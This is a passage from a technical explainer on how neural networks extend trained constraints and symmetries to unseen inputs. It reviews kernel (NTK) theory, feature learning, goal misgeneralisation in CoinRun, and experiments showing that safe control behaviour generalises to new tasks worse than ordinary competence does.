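The activation functions must also be compatible with the transformation. Most common architectures meet the second condition, but a convolutional network with lopsided filters (the small grids of weights it slides across the image) does not. If the architecture forces some of a filter's corners to be zero but not others, rotating the filter can put a nonzero weight in a corner that must be zero.

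They tested this with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on MNIST with random quarter-turns. The table gives the average number of rotations, out of 4, that received the same label as the unrotated image. The CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to greyscale, were the unfamiliar inputs:

| Ensemble | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric filters | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Lopsided filters, symmetric initial weights | 3.96 | 3.82 |
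| Lopsided filters, ordinary initial weights | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The order is what the theorem would suggest, but the lopsided ensembles came closer to invariance than it can explain. The third ensemble, which violates both assumptions, also seemed to become more invariant during training. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that training may make ensembles more symmetric, whereas the theorem shows only that an ensemble that starts symmetric stays so. Comparing labels can also miss differences, because the class probabilities can change considerably without changing which class is most probable. On CIFAR-10, a measure of how much those probabilities differ was about 16 times as large for the third ensemble as for the first.

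The matching paths also suggest a method that needs less computation. Averaging a network and its rotated twins at one image gives the same result as averaging the network alone over the image's orbit. An engineer can therefore train one network, run it on all k rotations of an input and average the outputs, which gives exact invariance for any weights. Gerken and Kessel mention this as an established alternative. An ensemble has the advantage that disagreement among its members also indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

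### What augmentation does for a single network

Most deployed systems use one network and run it once on each input, so the theorems about averages do not cover them. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, cite 2023 work by Moskalev and colleagues showing that a network trained on augmented data may not be equivariant outside the training distribution.

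In the later clothing-to-digits test, a single network trained with augmentation assigned an average of 2.41 of the 3 other quarter-turns the same label as the unrotated digit, so about 20% of the turns changed the label. With an ensemble of 100 networks, about 5% did. With 16 rotations, the figures were about 22% for the single network and 5% for the ensemble.

These results are compatible with the ensemble theorems, because averaging over the ensemble cancels the remainder from the initial weights, while a single network keeps it. After long training, the remainder tends to be small at inputs similar to the training orbits, so a single network can score well on an invariance test that uses such images but poorly on other images.

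### When one pose is missing

Perin and Deny asked whether training a network on every part of some orbits helps it recognise the unseen parts of others. They compared the network to a child who has turned a few toys over in every direction but has only seen heavy furniture upright, and asked whether experience with the toys would help the child recognise an upturned sofa.

One experiment used eight rotated copies of every MNIST digit, 45 degrees apart. The training data included all eight poses for nine of the digit classes but left out the upright pose for the tenth. The experiment tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate), with each digit in turn as the incomplete class.

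All three networks classified new digits in the covered poses about as well as the training images, but they were considerably less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) did not improve accuracy on the missing pose, so there was no sign of grokking, the sudden generalisation that some networks show long after they have fitted the training data. Using more rotation angles helped all three networks, and with enough angles they classified the missing pose correctly.

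The missing pose breaks the second step of Gerken and Kessel's proof. Rotating the whole training set by 45 degrees no longer just reorders the data, because some images of the incomplete class rotate into the upright pose, which the original set lacks for that class. The nine complete classes do not fix this, because their images do not fill the gaps in the tenth class's orbits.

### Class separation against orbit density

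To explain the failures, Perin and Deny calculated what kernel regression, the long-training limit of the NTK formula, predicts for a missing pose. In the simplest case, two classes have one image each, shown in N poses. Class A is labelled +1 and class B is labelled −1, and one pose of A is missing. The 2N pictures are listed as A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are, counting around from the end of the list to the start, the kernel matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

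The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves that go around the list a whole number of times. The fastest wave alternates between +1 and −1, so it matches the labels exactly. Perin and Deny show that the error at the missing pose, as a fraction of the correct label, is

ε = (1/λ_alt) / average(1/λ)

where λ_alt is the eigenvalue of the alternating wave and the average runs over all 2N eigenvalues. The prediction is 1 − ε times the correct label, so the network classifies the missing pose correctly when ε is below 1.

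Take two poses per class, and let each picture have a similarity of 0.4 to both pictures of the other class but only 0.1 to the other pose of its own. This can happen with real digits: as Perin and Deny point out, an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The kernel matrix is

[1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4; 0.4, 1, 0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.4; 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 1]

Its eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, with 0.3 belonging to the alternating wave. Then ε = 3.33/1.52 = 2.19, so the prediction for the missing picture is −1.19 instead of +1. The two class B pictures move the output towards their own label, and the remaining class A picture is too dissimilar to the missing one to offset this. If the similarities were 0.1 between classes and 0.4 within a class, ε would be 0.70 and the prediction would be 0.30, which has the right sign.

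The ratio depends on how far apart the classes are and how densely the poses fill each orbit. Separating the classes raises λ_alt, which lowers the numerator. Adding poses makes neighbouring pictures nearly identical under the kernel, so the patterns that distinguish them have very small eigenvalues. The inverses of these eigenvalues are large and raise the denominator.

Perin and Deny illustrate this with two rings of points, one ring for each class, and a Gaussian kernel. The table applies their formula to rings of radius 1 and the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points. It gives the prediction for a missing point whose correct label is +1:

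| Points per ring | Rings 0.83 apart | Rings 1.52 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

With the closer rings, increasing from two to four points makes the prediction worse because it brings points of the other class closer to the gap. With eight points, the missing point's neighbours on its own ring are close enough to outweigh the points of the other class. The network fills this small gap from nearby examples, which doesn't require it to have learned anything about rotation. Similarly, a fine grid of constrained states leaves only small gaps for a smooth policy to fill.

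Real digits do not give an exactly circulant matrix, because images of two different digits are not evenly interleaved. Perin and Deny made the matrix circulant by averaging along its diagonals, which they admit is not justified in advance. The errors calculated from the averaged matrix still tracked those from the exact kernel calculation for fully connected networks, and agreed qualitatively with those of trained finite-width networks.

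With several images per class, averaging the formula over pairs of orbits no longer gave the right size of error, but it still distinguished easier datasets from harder ones. For all ten classes, with 13 images in each, the predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained network both rose gradually with the number of angles, without a jump that would suggest the network had suddenly learned the symmetry.

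### When the architecture supplies the missing pose

Convolutional networks treat shifted images alike to some extent, but they are not always invariant to shifts. Perin and Deny compared two versions on digits shifted sideways, with pixels wrapping around from one edge to the other. The first version, whose last layer has a separate weight for every image position, generalised poorly to a missing shift, as their formula predicted. The second averages each feature over all positions before the last layer (global average pooling), and its error at the missing shift was zero to numerical precision.

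The formula accounts for the difference. With pooling, the kernel has the same values for an image and its shifted copies, so some eigenvalues are zero and the average inverse eigenvalue is infinite. The network computes the same output for the shift missing from the training set as for the shifts that were present.

Pooling does not build rotation symmetry into a network. The pooled network still had remarkably low, though nonzero, errors on missing rotations, and the circulant approximation was less accurate for this network. Perin and Deny suspect that the network relies on small local shapes shared by rotated copies of a digit, but they have no full theory of this. A variant with non-overlapping filters misclassified some pairs of digits.

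They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture. Their theory supports this only for a fixed kernel, and they leave open whether networks that learn features could transfer a symmetry from complete classes to incomplete ones.

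## How feature learning changes the prediction

In linearised training, the architecture and initial weights fix the similarity between states before training begins. The kernel similarity between an upturned sofa and an upright one stays the same however many pictures of turned toys the training set contains. Ordinary networks change their internal representation as they train, and their kernel changes with it. Training a constraint at sampled states can then change the network's output at states where the initial kernel would have left it almost unchanged, including some where the constraint should not apply.

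### What keeps the kernel fixed

The earlier equation for how fast the outputs change holds for any network under gradient flow, as long as the kernel is computed from the current weights (the empirical NTK). If this kernel changes during training, no simple formula predicts the final outputs from the start of training, because the kernel at each moment depends on all the training before it. Predicting one small step ahead still works, as in Varga and colleagues' method.

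Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the fixed kernel to the scale of the network's output more than to its width. With squared loss, training is lazy (another word for linearised) when

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

The first factor is the correction training has to make. Df is how fast the output changes with the weights, and D²f is how fast Df changes. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the network's output by 100 divides this ratio by 100.

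A toy network with two weights shows the effect:

f(u, v) = (a² − s²) · u + (b² − s²) · v

Both a and b start at s, so the output starts at zero. Suppose an engineer trains it on one state, u = 1 and v = 0, with label 1. Training raises a² to s² + 1 and leaves b alone, so the network computes f = u whatever s was. Its kernel is 4a²uu′ + 4b²vv′, which depends heavily on s:

| Initial weight s | Ratio | Kernel weight on v relative to u after training | Share of a small correction at (1, 1) that reaches (0, 1) |
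|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.01 | 1% |

The three trained networks give identical outputs at every state, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. But a constraint added afterwards would extend to other states differently in each network.

The effect of width depends on the factor that multiplies each hidden unit's contribution to the output. If the network has n hidden units and the factor is 1/√n, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n, as shown earlier. If the factor is 1/n, each unit has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is. Chizat and colleagues trained both versions to imitate a network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. As the width grew, the 1/√n version generalised poorly, while the test error of the 1/n version stayed relatively close to zero.

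Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered every way of scaling the weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. If training neither blows up nor stands still, they proved, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, never both. The usual default scaling leads to a fixed kernel, because its learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer's weights move as far as they can without blowing up. (The theorem concerns the limit, and ordinary networks of finite width do learn features under the default scaling.)

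Yang and Hu show that the untrained network's output is zero in the feature-learning limit, so no random initial output remains after training. Their construction also implies that different random starts lead to the same trained function. By Nordenfors and Flinth's theorem, a single network in this limit should then be invariant under the symmetry after full augmentation, with no need for an ensemble.

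It is hard to measure how far practical networks are from the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues made two image classifiers lazy by multiplying their outputs by ten million. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other. But the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so much of the drop came from failing to fit the data. Two other methods with fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so feature learning may account for a gap closer to 6 points than 30.

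A comment under the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* describes a study that compared trained networks with predictions from their initial kernels. The kernels were less accurate than the trained networks by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap without closing it.

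### The kernel before and after training

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, measured the change directly. They trained a network with 51,712 weights on 4,096 points from a four-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and summarised its kernel by an effective dimension:

d = Σ_j (μ_j / (μ_j + t))²

The μ_j are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by the number of points, and t is a threshold. An eigenvalue far above t adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below t adds almost nothing. The effective dimension is therefore roughly the number of output patterns the kernel can produce easily. With t at about 0.01, its median over ten runs fell from 12.6 before training to 3.52 afterwards.

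This suggests that a constraint matching one of the remaining patterns would need few samples, while one that matches none of them would be harder to teach than before training. An engineer cannot determine which case applies from the effective dimension alone.

Kharel and colleagues also prove that a low effective dimension, adjusted for the curvature of the loss, limits the gap between training error and error on new noisy labels at the same inputs. The theorem therefore does not cover unseen states. Their experiments did use new inputs, and a score modelled on the theorem was 1.6 to 2.9 times the actual gap across six set-ups, which is close for a bound of this kind.

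The kernel formula can still describe a network that has learned features if the kernel is computed at the end of training. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that this final kernel matches the trained network's performance. The final kernel helps explain where a constraint spread, but an engineer cannot compute it until training is over.

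### How training reweights the inputs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a specific mechanism for the change. A layer's weight matrix W stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others, and WᵀW records by how much. They propose that during training WᵀW becomes proportional to the average gradient outer product:

M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The gradient here is taken with respect to the layer's input, not the weights. For the first layer, each diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope of the output along one input coordinate. Training thus gives more weight to the directions the output already depends on, which strengthens that dependence.

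Their proofs cover special cases, such as training one layer at a time under simplifying assumptions. The experiments are broader, with a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices across 121 classification tasks.

The same mechanism can let a kernel method learn features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fit a kernel model, compute M, use M to measure distances in a new kernel, and repeat. Over the 121 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 83.76% to 85.37%. A fixed NTK scored 82.70% and ordinary neural networks scored 79.37%, so feature learning did not by itself give networks an advantage on these small tabular datasets.

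To see what reweighting does to a constraint, let a state have two coordinates, u and v, and let the kernel be

K = exp(−(du² + dv²)/2)

where du and dv are the differences between two states. The output starts at zero, and training raises it to 1 at a single constrained state. At a state with the same u but with v different by 3, the output is exp(−4.5) = 0.011. If earlier training has cut the weight on dv² to 0.01, the output there is exp(−0.045) = 0.956. A constraint of f ≥ 0.9 now holds at a state where it previously failed, and the engineer has added no labels.

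The weight can fall this far quickly. Suppose four task states lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, labeled +1 where u = 1 and −1 where u = 0. A kernel model fitted to these labels has a slope of 1.54 along u and 0.38 along v at each corner. Squaring the slopes gives v 6% of u's weight. After u's weight is reset to 1 and the process is repeated, v has 0.04% of u's weight.

The same reweighting does harm if the constraint should depend on v. Suppose the output should be 1 at the constrained state but 0 at the state where v differs by 3. With the reduced weight on v, the output at the second state is 0.956, so the network wrongly applies the constraint there. An engineer can add that state to the training set with label 0, but the two states are now nearly identical under the kernel. Training therefore corrects the difference between their outputs about 44 times as slowly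 as the average, unless it also restores some weight to v. Under the original kernel, the two rates would have been almost equal.

### The argument for transfer

The case that feature learning makes constraints transfer rests on three premises:

- The training data identify the feature on which the constraint depends.
- The network learns that feature.
- The output keeps depending on it at unseen states and after further training.

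If all three hold, the constraint should carry over to states that differ from the training states in every other respect.

### Whether the data identify the right feature

Suppose u and v are always equal in training, so the only task states are (0, 0) with label −1 and (1, 1) with label +1. The gradient of the fitted function at both states points along the diagonal, and M depends only on u + v. If the distance between the two training states stays the same, the formula for squared distance changes from du² + dv² to (du + dv)²/2.

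A constraint that should depend only on u now generalises poorly. At du = 3 and dv = −3, where u is quite different, similarity to the constrained state rises from 0.0001 to 1. At du = 0 and dv = 3, where the constraint should still hold, similarity is only 0.105. The mechanism also gives more weight to whichever feature varies more. If the second task state were (1, 3), v would get nine times the weight of u, whichever one the constraint depended on.

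Agents trained on the video game CoinRun are a well-known example of this ambiguity. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

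A success rate alone can hide the mistake. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference might come only from better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends.

Modest variation in training can be enough to separate the two features. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins placed anywhere. The two-coordinate example behaves similarly when the task states are (0, 0), (0, 0.2), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1) and the labels follow u. Although u and v are still strongly correlated, one round of reweighting reduces v's weight to about 1% of u's.

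That result depends on accurate labels. If two states 0.2 apart along v have labels that differ by 0.2 only because of labeling error, the fitted function has an average slope of 1 between them, almost as steep as its slope along u. Noisy rewards or inconsistent human ratings could therefore keep an irrelevant feature in the kernel.

The misleading feature may also be one that nobody thought to vary. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right 90.79% of the time. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. More photographs from the same source would probably have contained the same correlation between the eyes and lipstick.

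When two features fit the data equally well, which one the network learns depends on its built-in biases. The forum post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* proposes inferring these biases from the kernel, for example by checking whether a lion in snow is more similar under the kernel to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass. An engineer could in principle check a constraint this way before relying on it. But the post tested the method on only five data points, and some predictions conflicted with the trained network in ways the post could not explain.

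### Whether the network learns the feature

In theory, feature learning can have a clear advantage when only a few directions of the input matter. Yang and Hu cite a proof that networks with the 1/n factor, unlike those in the NTK limit, can find these directions, so their generalisation bounds do not depend on the total number of inputs. If only one of eight inputs affects the output and the network has learned to ignore the others, the earlier covering argument needs 20 samples instead of 2.56 × 10¹⁰.

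A network may satisfy a constraint at every sample before it has learned the feature that would make the constraint hold at unseen states. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 500 images of airplanes from 53 of trucks, after adding a small star to the corner of each image, white or black depending on the class. Training accuracy reached almost 100% while accuracy on test images, which also had stars, stayed at roughly 80%. As training continued, the first layer gave more weight to the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

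An engineer who stopped training once the network fit the training labels would have missed the improvement. But longer training does not reliably help, since the networks that Perin and Deny trained on incomplete orbits showed no late rise. The usefulness of a late rise also depends on the feature the network learns. If the constraint concerned trucks, a network that relied on the star would fail on any truck without one.

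Pretraining, in which a network learns one task before another, might supply the feature in advance. If the kernel is fixed, however, pretraining can only change the starting outputs f_0. In the discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, one participant objects that a better starting point can still speed up training and influence which solution it reaches. The post's author replies that this helps only if the feature has the same relationship to the output in both tasks. If the new task reverses the sign of the labels, the pretrained starting point hurts. A network whose kernel has changed does not have this limitation, because a large weight on u is useful whether the output should rise or fall with u.

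### Whether the output keeps depending on it

More training can make a network abandon a rule it had already applied to unseen cases. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies in-context learning, where a network works out a task from examples in its input. Each input contains L pairs (x_i, y_i), where y_i = β · x_i plus noise, followed by one x without its y. The list of coefficients β defines the task, and training uses only T different tasks.

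Two strategies do well on the training tasks. One estimates β from the examples, which also works for new tasks. The other identifies which of the T training tasks best explains the examples and applies it. The second has the lower training loss because every training example comes from one of those tasks.

As the number of training samples grew, kernel models first predicted from the average training task, then came close to estimating β, and finally moved towards the memorised training tasks. Turnbull and Simon explain this by the order in which a kernel learns polynomials. A simple term, built from the products y_i x_i, already recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of β on average, where d is the number of coefficients. More complicated terms pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. Error on the training tasks falls throughout, so someone monitoring only those tasks would not notice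 performance on new tasks getting worse.

Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on 256 tasks. These too approached the general solution before they began to memorise. Choosing training tasks whose distribution had a smaller fourth cumulant (a measure of how heavy its tails are) delayed memorisation. When the cumulant was zero, the transformer kept generalising for the whole run.

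Learning a different task can also undo the reweighting that protected a constraint. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the kernel gives full weight to u and 0.01 to v. If a task state differs from the constrained state by 3 along u, their similarity is 0.011, so updates at the task state barely change the output at the constrained state. If later training on a task that depends on v reverses the weights, the similarity rises to 0.956, and the same updates change the output at the constrained state almost as much as the output at the task state.

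### Transfer that does not need feature learning

Linear equations of the form a · y = 0, which can carry over exactly in linearised training, can also do so when the features change. Suppose the last layer computes f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ(x) stands for the features, and every label satisfies the equation. If W starts at zero, the outputs satisfy it too. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to W is

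Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ

Multiplying this by aᵀ gives zero, because a · f(x_i) and a · y_i are both zero. Each step of gradient descent therefore leaves aᵀW at zero, so a · f(x) = 0 at every state, including unseen ones. This result holds at any width and however much φ changes. It generally fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately.

Turnbull and Simon found that fixed features can also be enough for a less rigid rule. They trained a network with fixed random features on only four tasks, each with three coefficients. They chose the tasks to average zero and spread equally in every direction. The network began to solve new tasks after about a million samples and showed no memorisation after a billion. The careful choice of tasks mattered. When they instead drew tasks with eight coefficients at random, performance on new tasks kept improving until there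 were about 64 training tasks. They accept that feature learning makes the process more efficient, and their results cover only linear tasks with normally distributed inputs.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024), by Lippl and Stachenfeld, develops a kernel theory for inputs that combine several components and tests it on deep network architectures. They find that a network with random weights preserves the compositional structure of its inputs. Whether a kernel model handles a new combination of components depends on the statistics of the training data.

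A fixed kernel can predict the correct output at an unseen state, but whether it does depends on the similarities it assigns between states. Suppose a cart-pole controller is trained to apply a push of 0 when the pole is upright and still, 1 when it is leaning but still, and 1 when it is upright but falling. The correct push for the unseen state, leaning and falling, is 2. If two states have a similarity of 0.5 when they share either lean or motion, and 0 when they share neither, the kernel formula predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is correct. If the similarity for sharing one component is 0.4 instead, the prediction drops to 1.18, because the kernel treats each combination partly as a separate case.

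If the rule instead requires a push only when exactly one of the two signs is present, the correct answer for the unseen state is 0. The three training labels stay the same, so the fixed kernel still predicts 2 or 1.18. Feature learning cannot determine which rule is correct from these labels either, because they fit both rules equally well.

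## Experiments with control policies

Many control policies receive both the state and a description of their task, such as the position a drone should fly to. An input can therefore be unseen because the state is new, the task is new, or both. In simulations, trained behaviour has carried over much better to new states than to new tasks, although most of these experiments did not count constraint violations directly.

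### Constrained states in cart-pole and Lunar Lander

Varga and colleagues tested their kernel method on a shallow, wide ReLU network. They trained it on cart-pole, with the 18 constrained states described earlier, and on Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently on a pad. Their main result was that the agent learned faster, converging within a few episodes when the constraints were well chosen. They did not report how often the network violated the constraints at held-out states.

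The learning speed is indirect evidence that the constraints affected other states. The constrained cart-pole states lie beyond the angle that ends an episode, so the constraints can only have helped by changing the agent's actions at smaller angles. But they also gave the agent a large hint about how to do the task, because they included which way to push. In addition, the bounds were not meant to hold for most of the angles between the two constrained sides, since the probability of pushing left has to fall from 0.95 to 0.05 within that range.

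The experiments with constrained regions come closer to testing unseen states, because their rule covers whole discs of the state space. However, a fair test would need points outside the list that the method searches during training.

Varga and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the right action at the constrained states, which they consider a mild assumption for physical systems because their limits are usually known. Their caveat about high dimensions is more serious. A Lunar Lander state consists of eight numbers, two of which only record whether a leg is touching the ground. A grid with 20 values for each of the other six would contain 64 million states for each combination of leg contacts.

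### A danger zone without its guard

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) counted violations in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. Their agent moved a point in steps of 0.05 around a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. In the centre was a circular danger zone of radius 0.4, with an inner core of radius 0.2. Each episode had a random start and a random goal, both outside the zone, so the direct route often ran through it. Safety measures applied only during training, so at test time the agent could move anywhere and any avoidance had to come from the policy itself.

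Their algorithm, GCSL-NF, trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a given goal. Each trajectory provides two kinds of label. It counts as a success for every place it later reached, even if that was not the goal. For the original goal, the label is a learned estimate of how close the agent finished. Zhang and colleagues combined this with three safety measures:

- **Re-select:** if the preferred action would enter the zone, the agent takes the best safe action instead.
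- **Stay:** the simulator blocks the unsafe action and leaves the agent where it is.
- **Clamp:** training sets the label of every unsafe action to zero, without changing what the agent does.

There are five settings: each of the three measures alone, and clamping combined with each of the other two. The five rival algorithms could not use clamping because they have no suitable labels. Two of them learn from rewards, so they could include the rule only through a penalty.

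Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 test trajectories for each method and setting, spread over five training runs. They plotted the rates of entry into the core without stating the values in the text. Almost all versions of GCSL-NF reached the goal accurately and avoided the core. Two algorithms that only imitate relabelled successes avoided the core better with re-selection, but they were less accurate than GCSL-NF and did worse when the simulator held them in place. The reward-based algorithms either got near the goal but entered the core, or avoided the core only by staying far from it. (An agent that never moves has a perfect safety record, so a violation rate means little without a measure of performance.)

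Even if a method never entered the core in 5,000 trajectories, the 3/n rule from earlier would only bound its average entry rate across the five trained policies at about 0.06%. Five training runs are also weak evidence of how a sixth would turn out.

The test was also much more lenient than training. Training treated a move as unsafe if it crossed the boundary at 0.4, but the test counted only entries past 0.2, four steps further in, so an agent could cross the outer ring without affecting its score. For GCSL-NF, Zhang and colleagues also plotted how close the trajectories came to the centre, and they report that the agent goes around the zone.

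The test starts and goals were new samples from the training distribution, and the zone never moved. In this environment the policy receives only its position and its goal, so if the zone moved, the policy would keep avoiding the centre of the square. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint can hold after a guard is removed, but it doesn't test whether the constraint holds in new layouts.

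A second experiment in the same paper imposed a rule on whole routes. A trip from the bottom-left corner to the top-right had to pass through the top-left corner, and the return trip had to pass through the bottom-right. During training, routes that skipped the required corner got a label of zero. In 2,000 test trips per training run, GCSL-NF followed the rule more reliably than the two reward-based algorithms. Zhang and colleagues call the rule history-dependent because a policy may head for the goal only after visiting the required corner. However, a policy without memory can obey it by going up to the top edge and then right whenever the goal is at the top right, so the experiment is weaker evidence about rules that require a policy to remember what it has done.

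### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

In Zhang and colleagues' danger-zone experiment, the agent practised with a new random goal in every episode. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to imitate a teacher on only some tasks, then measured how much its actions differed from the teacher's on others. An unsafe teacher only does the task, while a safe teacher also avoids banned states or copes with disturbances. The researchers compared actions instead of rewards because safety requirements change the attainable reward.

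Slutzky and colleagues cite several earlier studies as evidence that safe behaviour often fails to carry over even when competence does. One of these, by Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), examines safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift in a diabetes testbed. Slutzky and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures come from poor training methods or from safety itself.

Their theory covers a linear system, where the state x, the action u and the disturbance w are lists of m numbers:

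x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by setting how much each deviation from zero matters, and R sets how much effort matters. Only Q varies between tasks. Both teachers set u = K(Q)x, where the matrix K(Q) depends on the task. The unsafe teacher minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size, a standard called H∞-robustness.

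For each teacher, the theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant of K, which is the largest possible change in K per unit change in Q. (In the covering argument, the Lipschitz constant described the trained network. Here it describes the teacher that the network has to imitate.) If the right controller changes quickly from task to task, a student should need more closely spaced training tasks. The result is

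Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector. The alignment factor α lies between zero and one, and equals one if A and B are largest in the same direction in which R is smallest.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- ‖A‖ must be less than 1 / (1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)), which is never more than 0.414. Without any control or disturbance, every state must therefore shrink by more than half at each step.
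- A, B and D must be symmetric, and all four fixed matrices must commute, so that a change of coordinates splits the system into separate one-dimensional systems.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor D may be zero.

The factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) can be arbitrarily large if ‖A‖ is small. It can also be less than one, in which case the theorem does not show that the safe controller is more sensitive than the unsafe one. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge this.

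In one dimension, both controllers follow from a short calculation. Let A = 0.25 and B = D = R = 1, and write the action as −k·x. The table shows how k depends on the task weight q:

| q | Unsafe k | Safe k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.250 |

The safe controller rises steeply until q is about 0.19. Above that, it stays constant and cancels everything that would carry over from one step to the next. Its steepest slope is 1.33, compared with 0.27 for the unsafe controller, so it is about five times as sensitive to the task. The theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.67 here.

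Some of that factor of five comes from the safe controller's larger actions. Doubling all of a teacher's actions doubles its Lipschitz constant without making it harder to imitate in relative terms. When each controller's slope is divided by its largest k, the safe controller is only about 2.5 times as sensitive.

Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the two Lipschitz constants numerically. For each random system, they computed both controllers for thousands of tasks and, for each controller, found the pair of tasks between which it changed fastest. The safe controller was consistently more sensitive to the task, including in systems that break the theorem's assumptions.

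### Results on new tasks

They then trained students in three settings. In the first, a linear system with ten state variables, a network learned the right action from 800 training tasks with 400 random states each.

In the second experiment, a network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 fixed cubes, and another had been trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The students were trained on 30 targets and tested on 10 new ones.

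The third setting used language models to create and update customer records in a web browser. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its safe version had seven rules in its prompt. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student, a small Llama model from Meta with about a billion weights, learned from demonstrations without seeing the rules. It was trained on 24 types of task and tested on 6 others.

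| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks, new trajectories or states | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher's action, divided by the squared size of that action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that don't match the teacher's exactly.

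On familiar tasks, the errors with both teachers were small for the linear system and the quadcopter, and similar for the customer records. On new tasks, the error with the safe teacher was about 120 times the error with the unsafe teacher for the linear system, and 6 to 8 times as large for the quadcopter. For the customer records, the unsafe student's error hardly rose on new tasks, while the safe student's rose by more than 9 percentage points.

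More training tasks did not remove the gap. In another version of the linear experiment, the student learned the matrix K(Q) directly from 64,000 tasks. Its error on new tasks was 12.7% with the safe teacher and 0.14% with the unsafe one. When Slutzky and colleagues increased the number of state variables to 20, the safe teacher became harder to fit even on the training tasks, with an error of 1.9% compared with 0.46%.

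### Whether task dependence explains the gap

Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap to the way safe behaviour depends on the task, which they argue is more complex than for ordinary competence. The linear experiment with 800 tasks is the cleanest test of this, because the states come from the same distribution for every task. A new task is the only thing that changes. (The systems have ‖A‖ = 0.5, so the theorem itself does not apply to them.)

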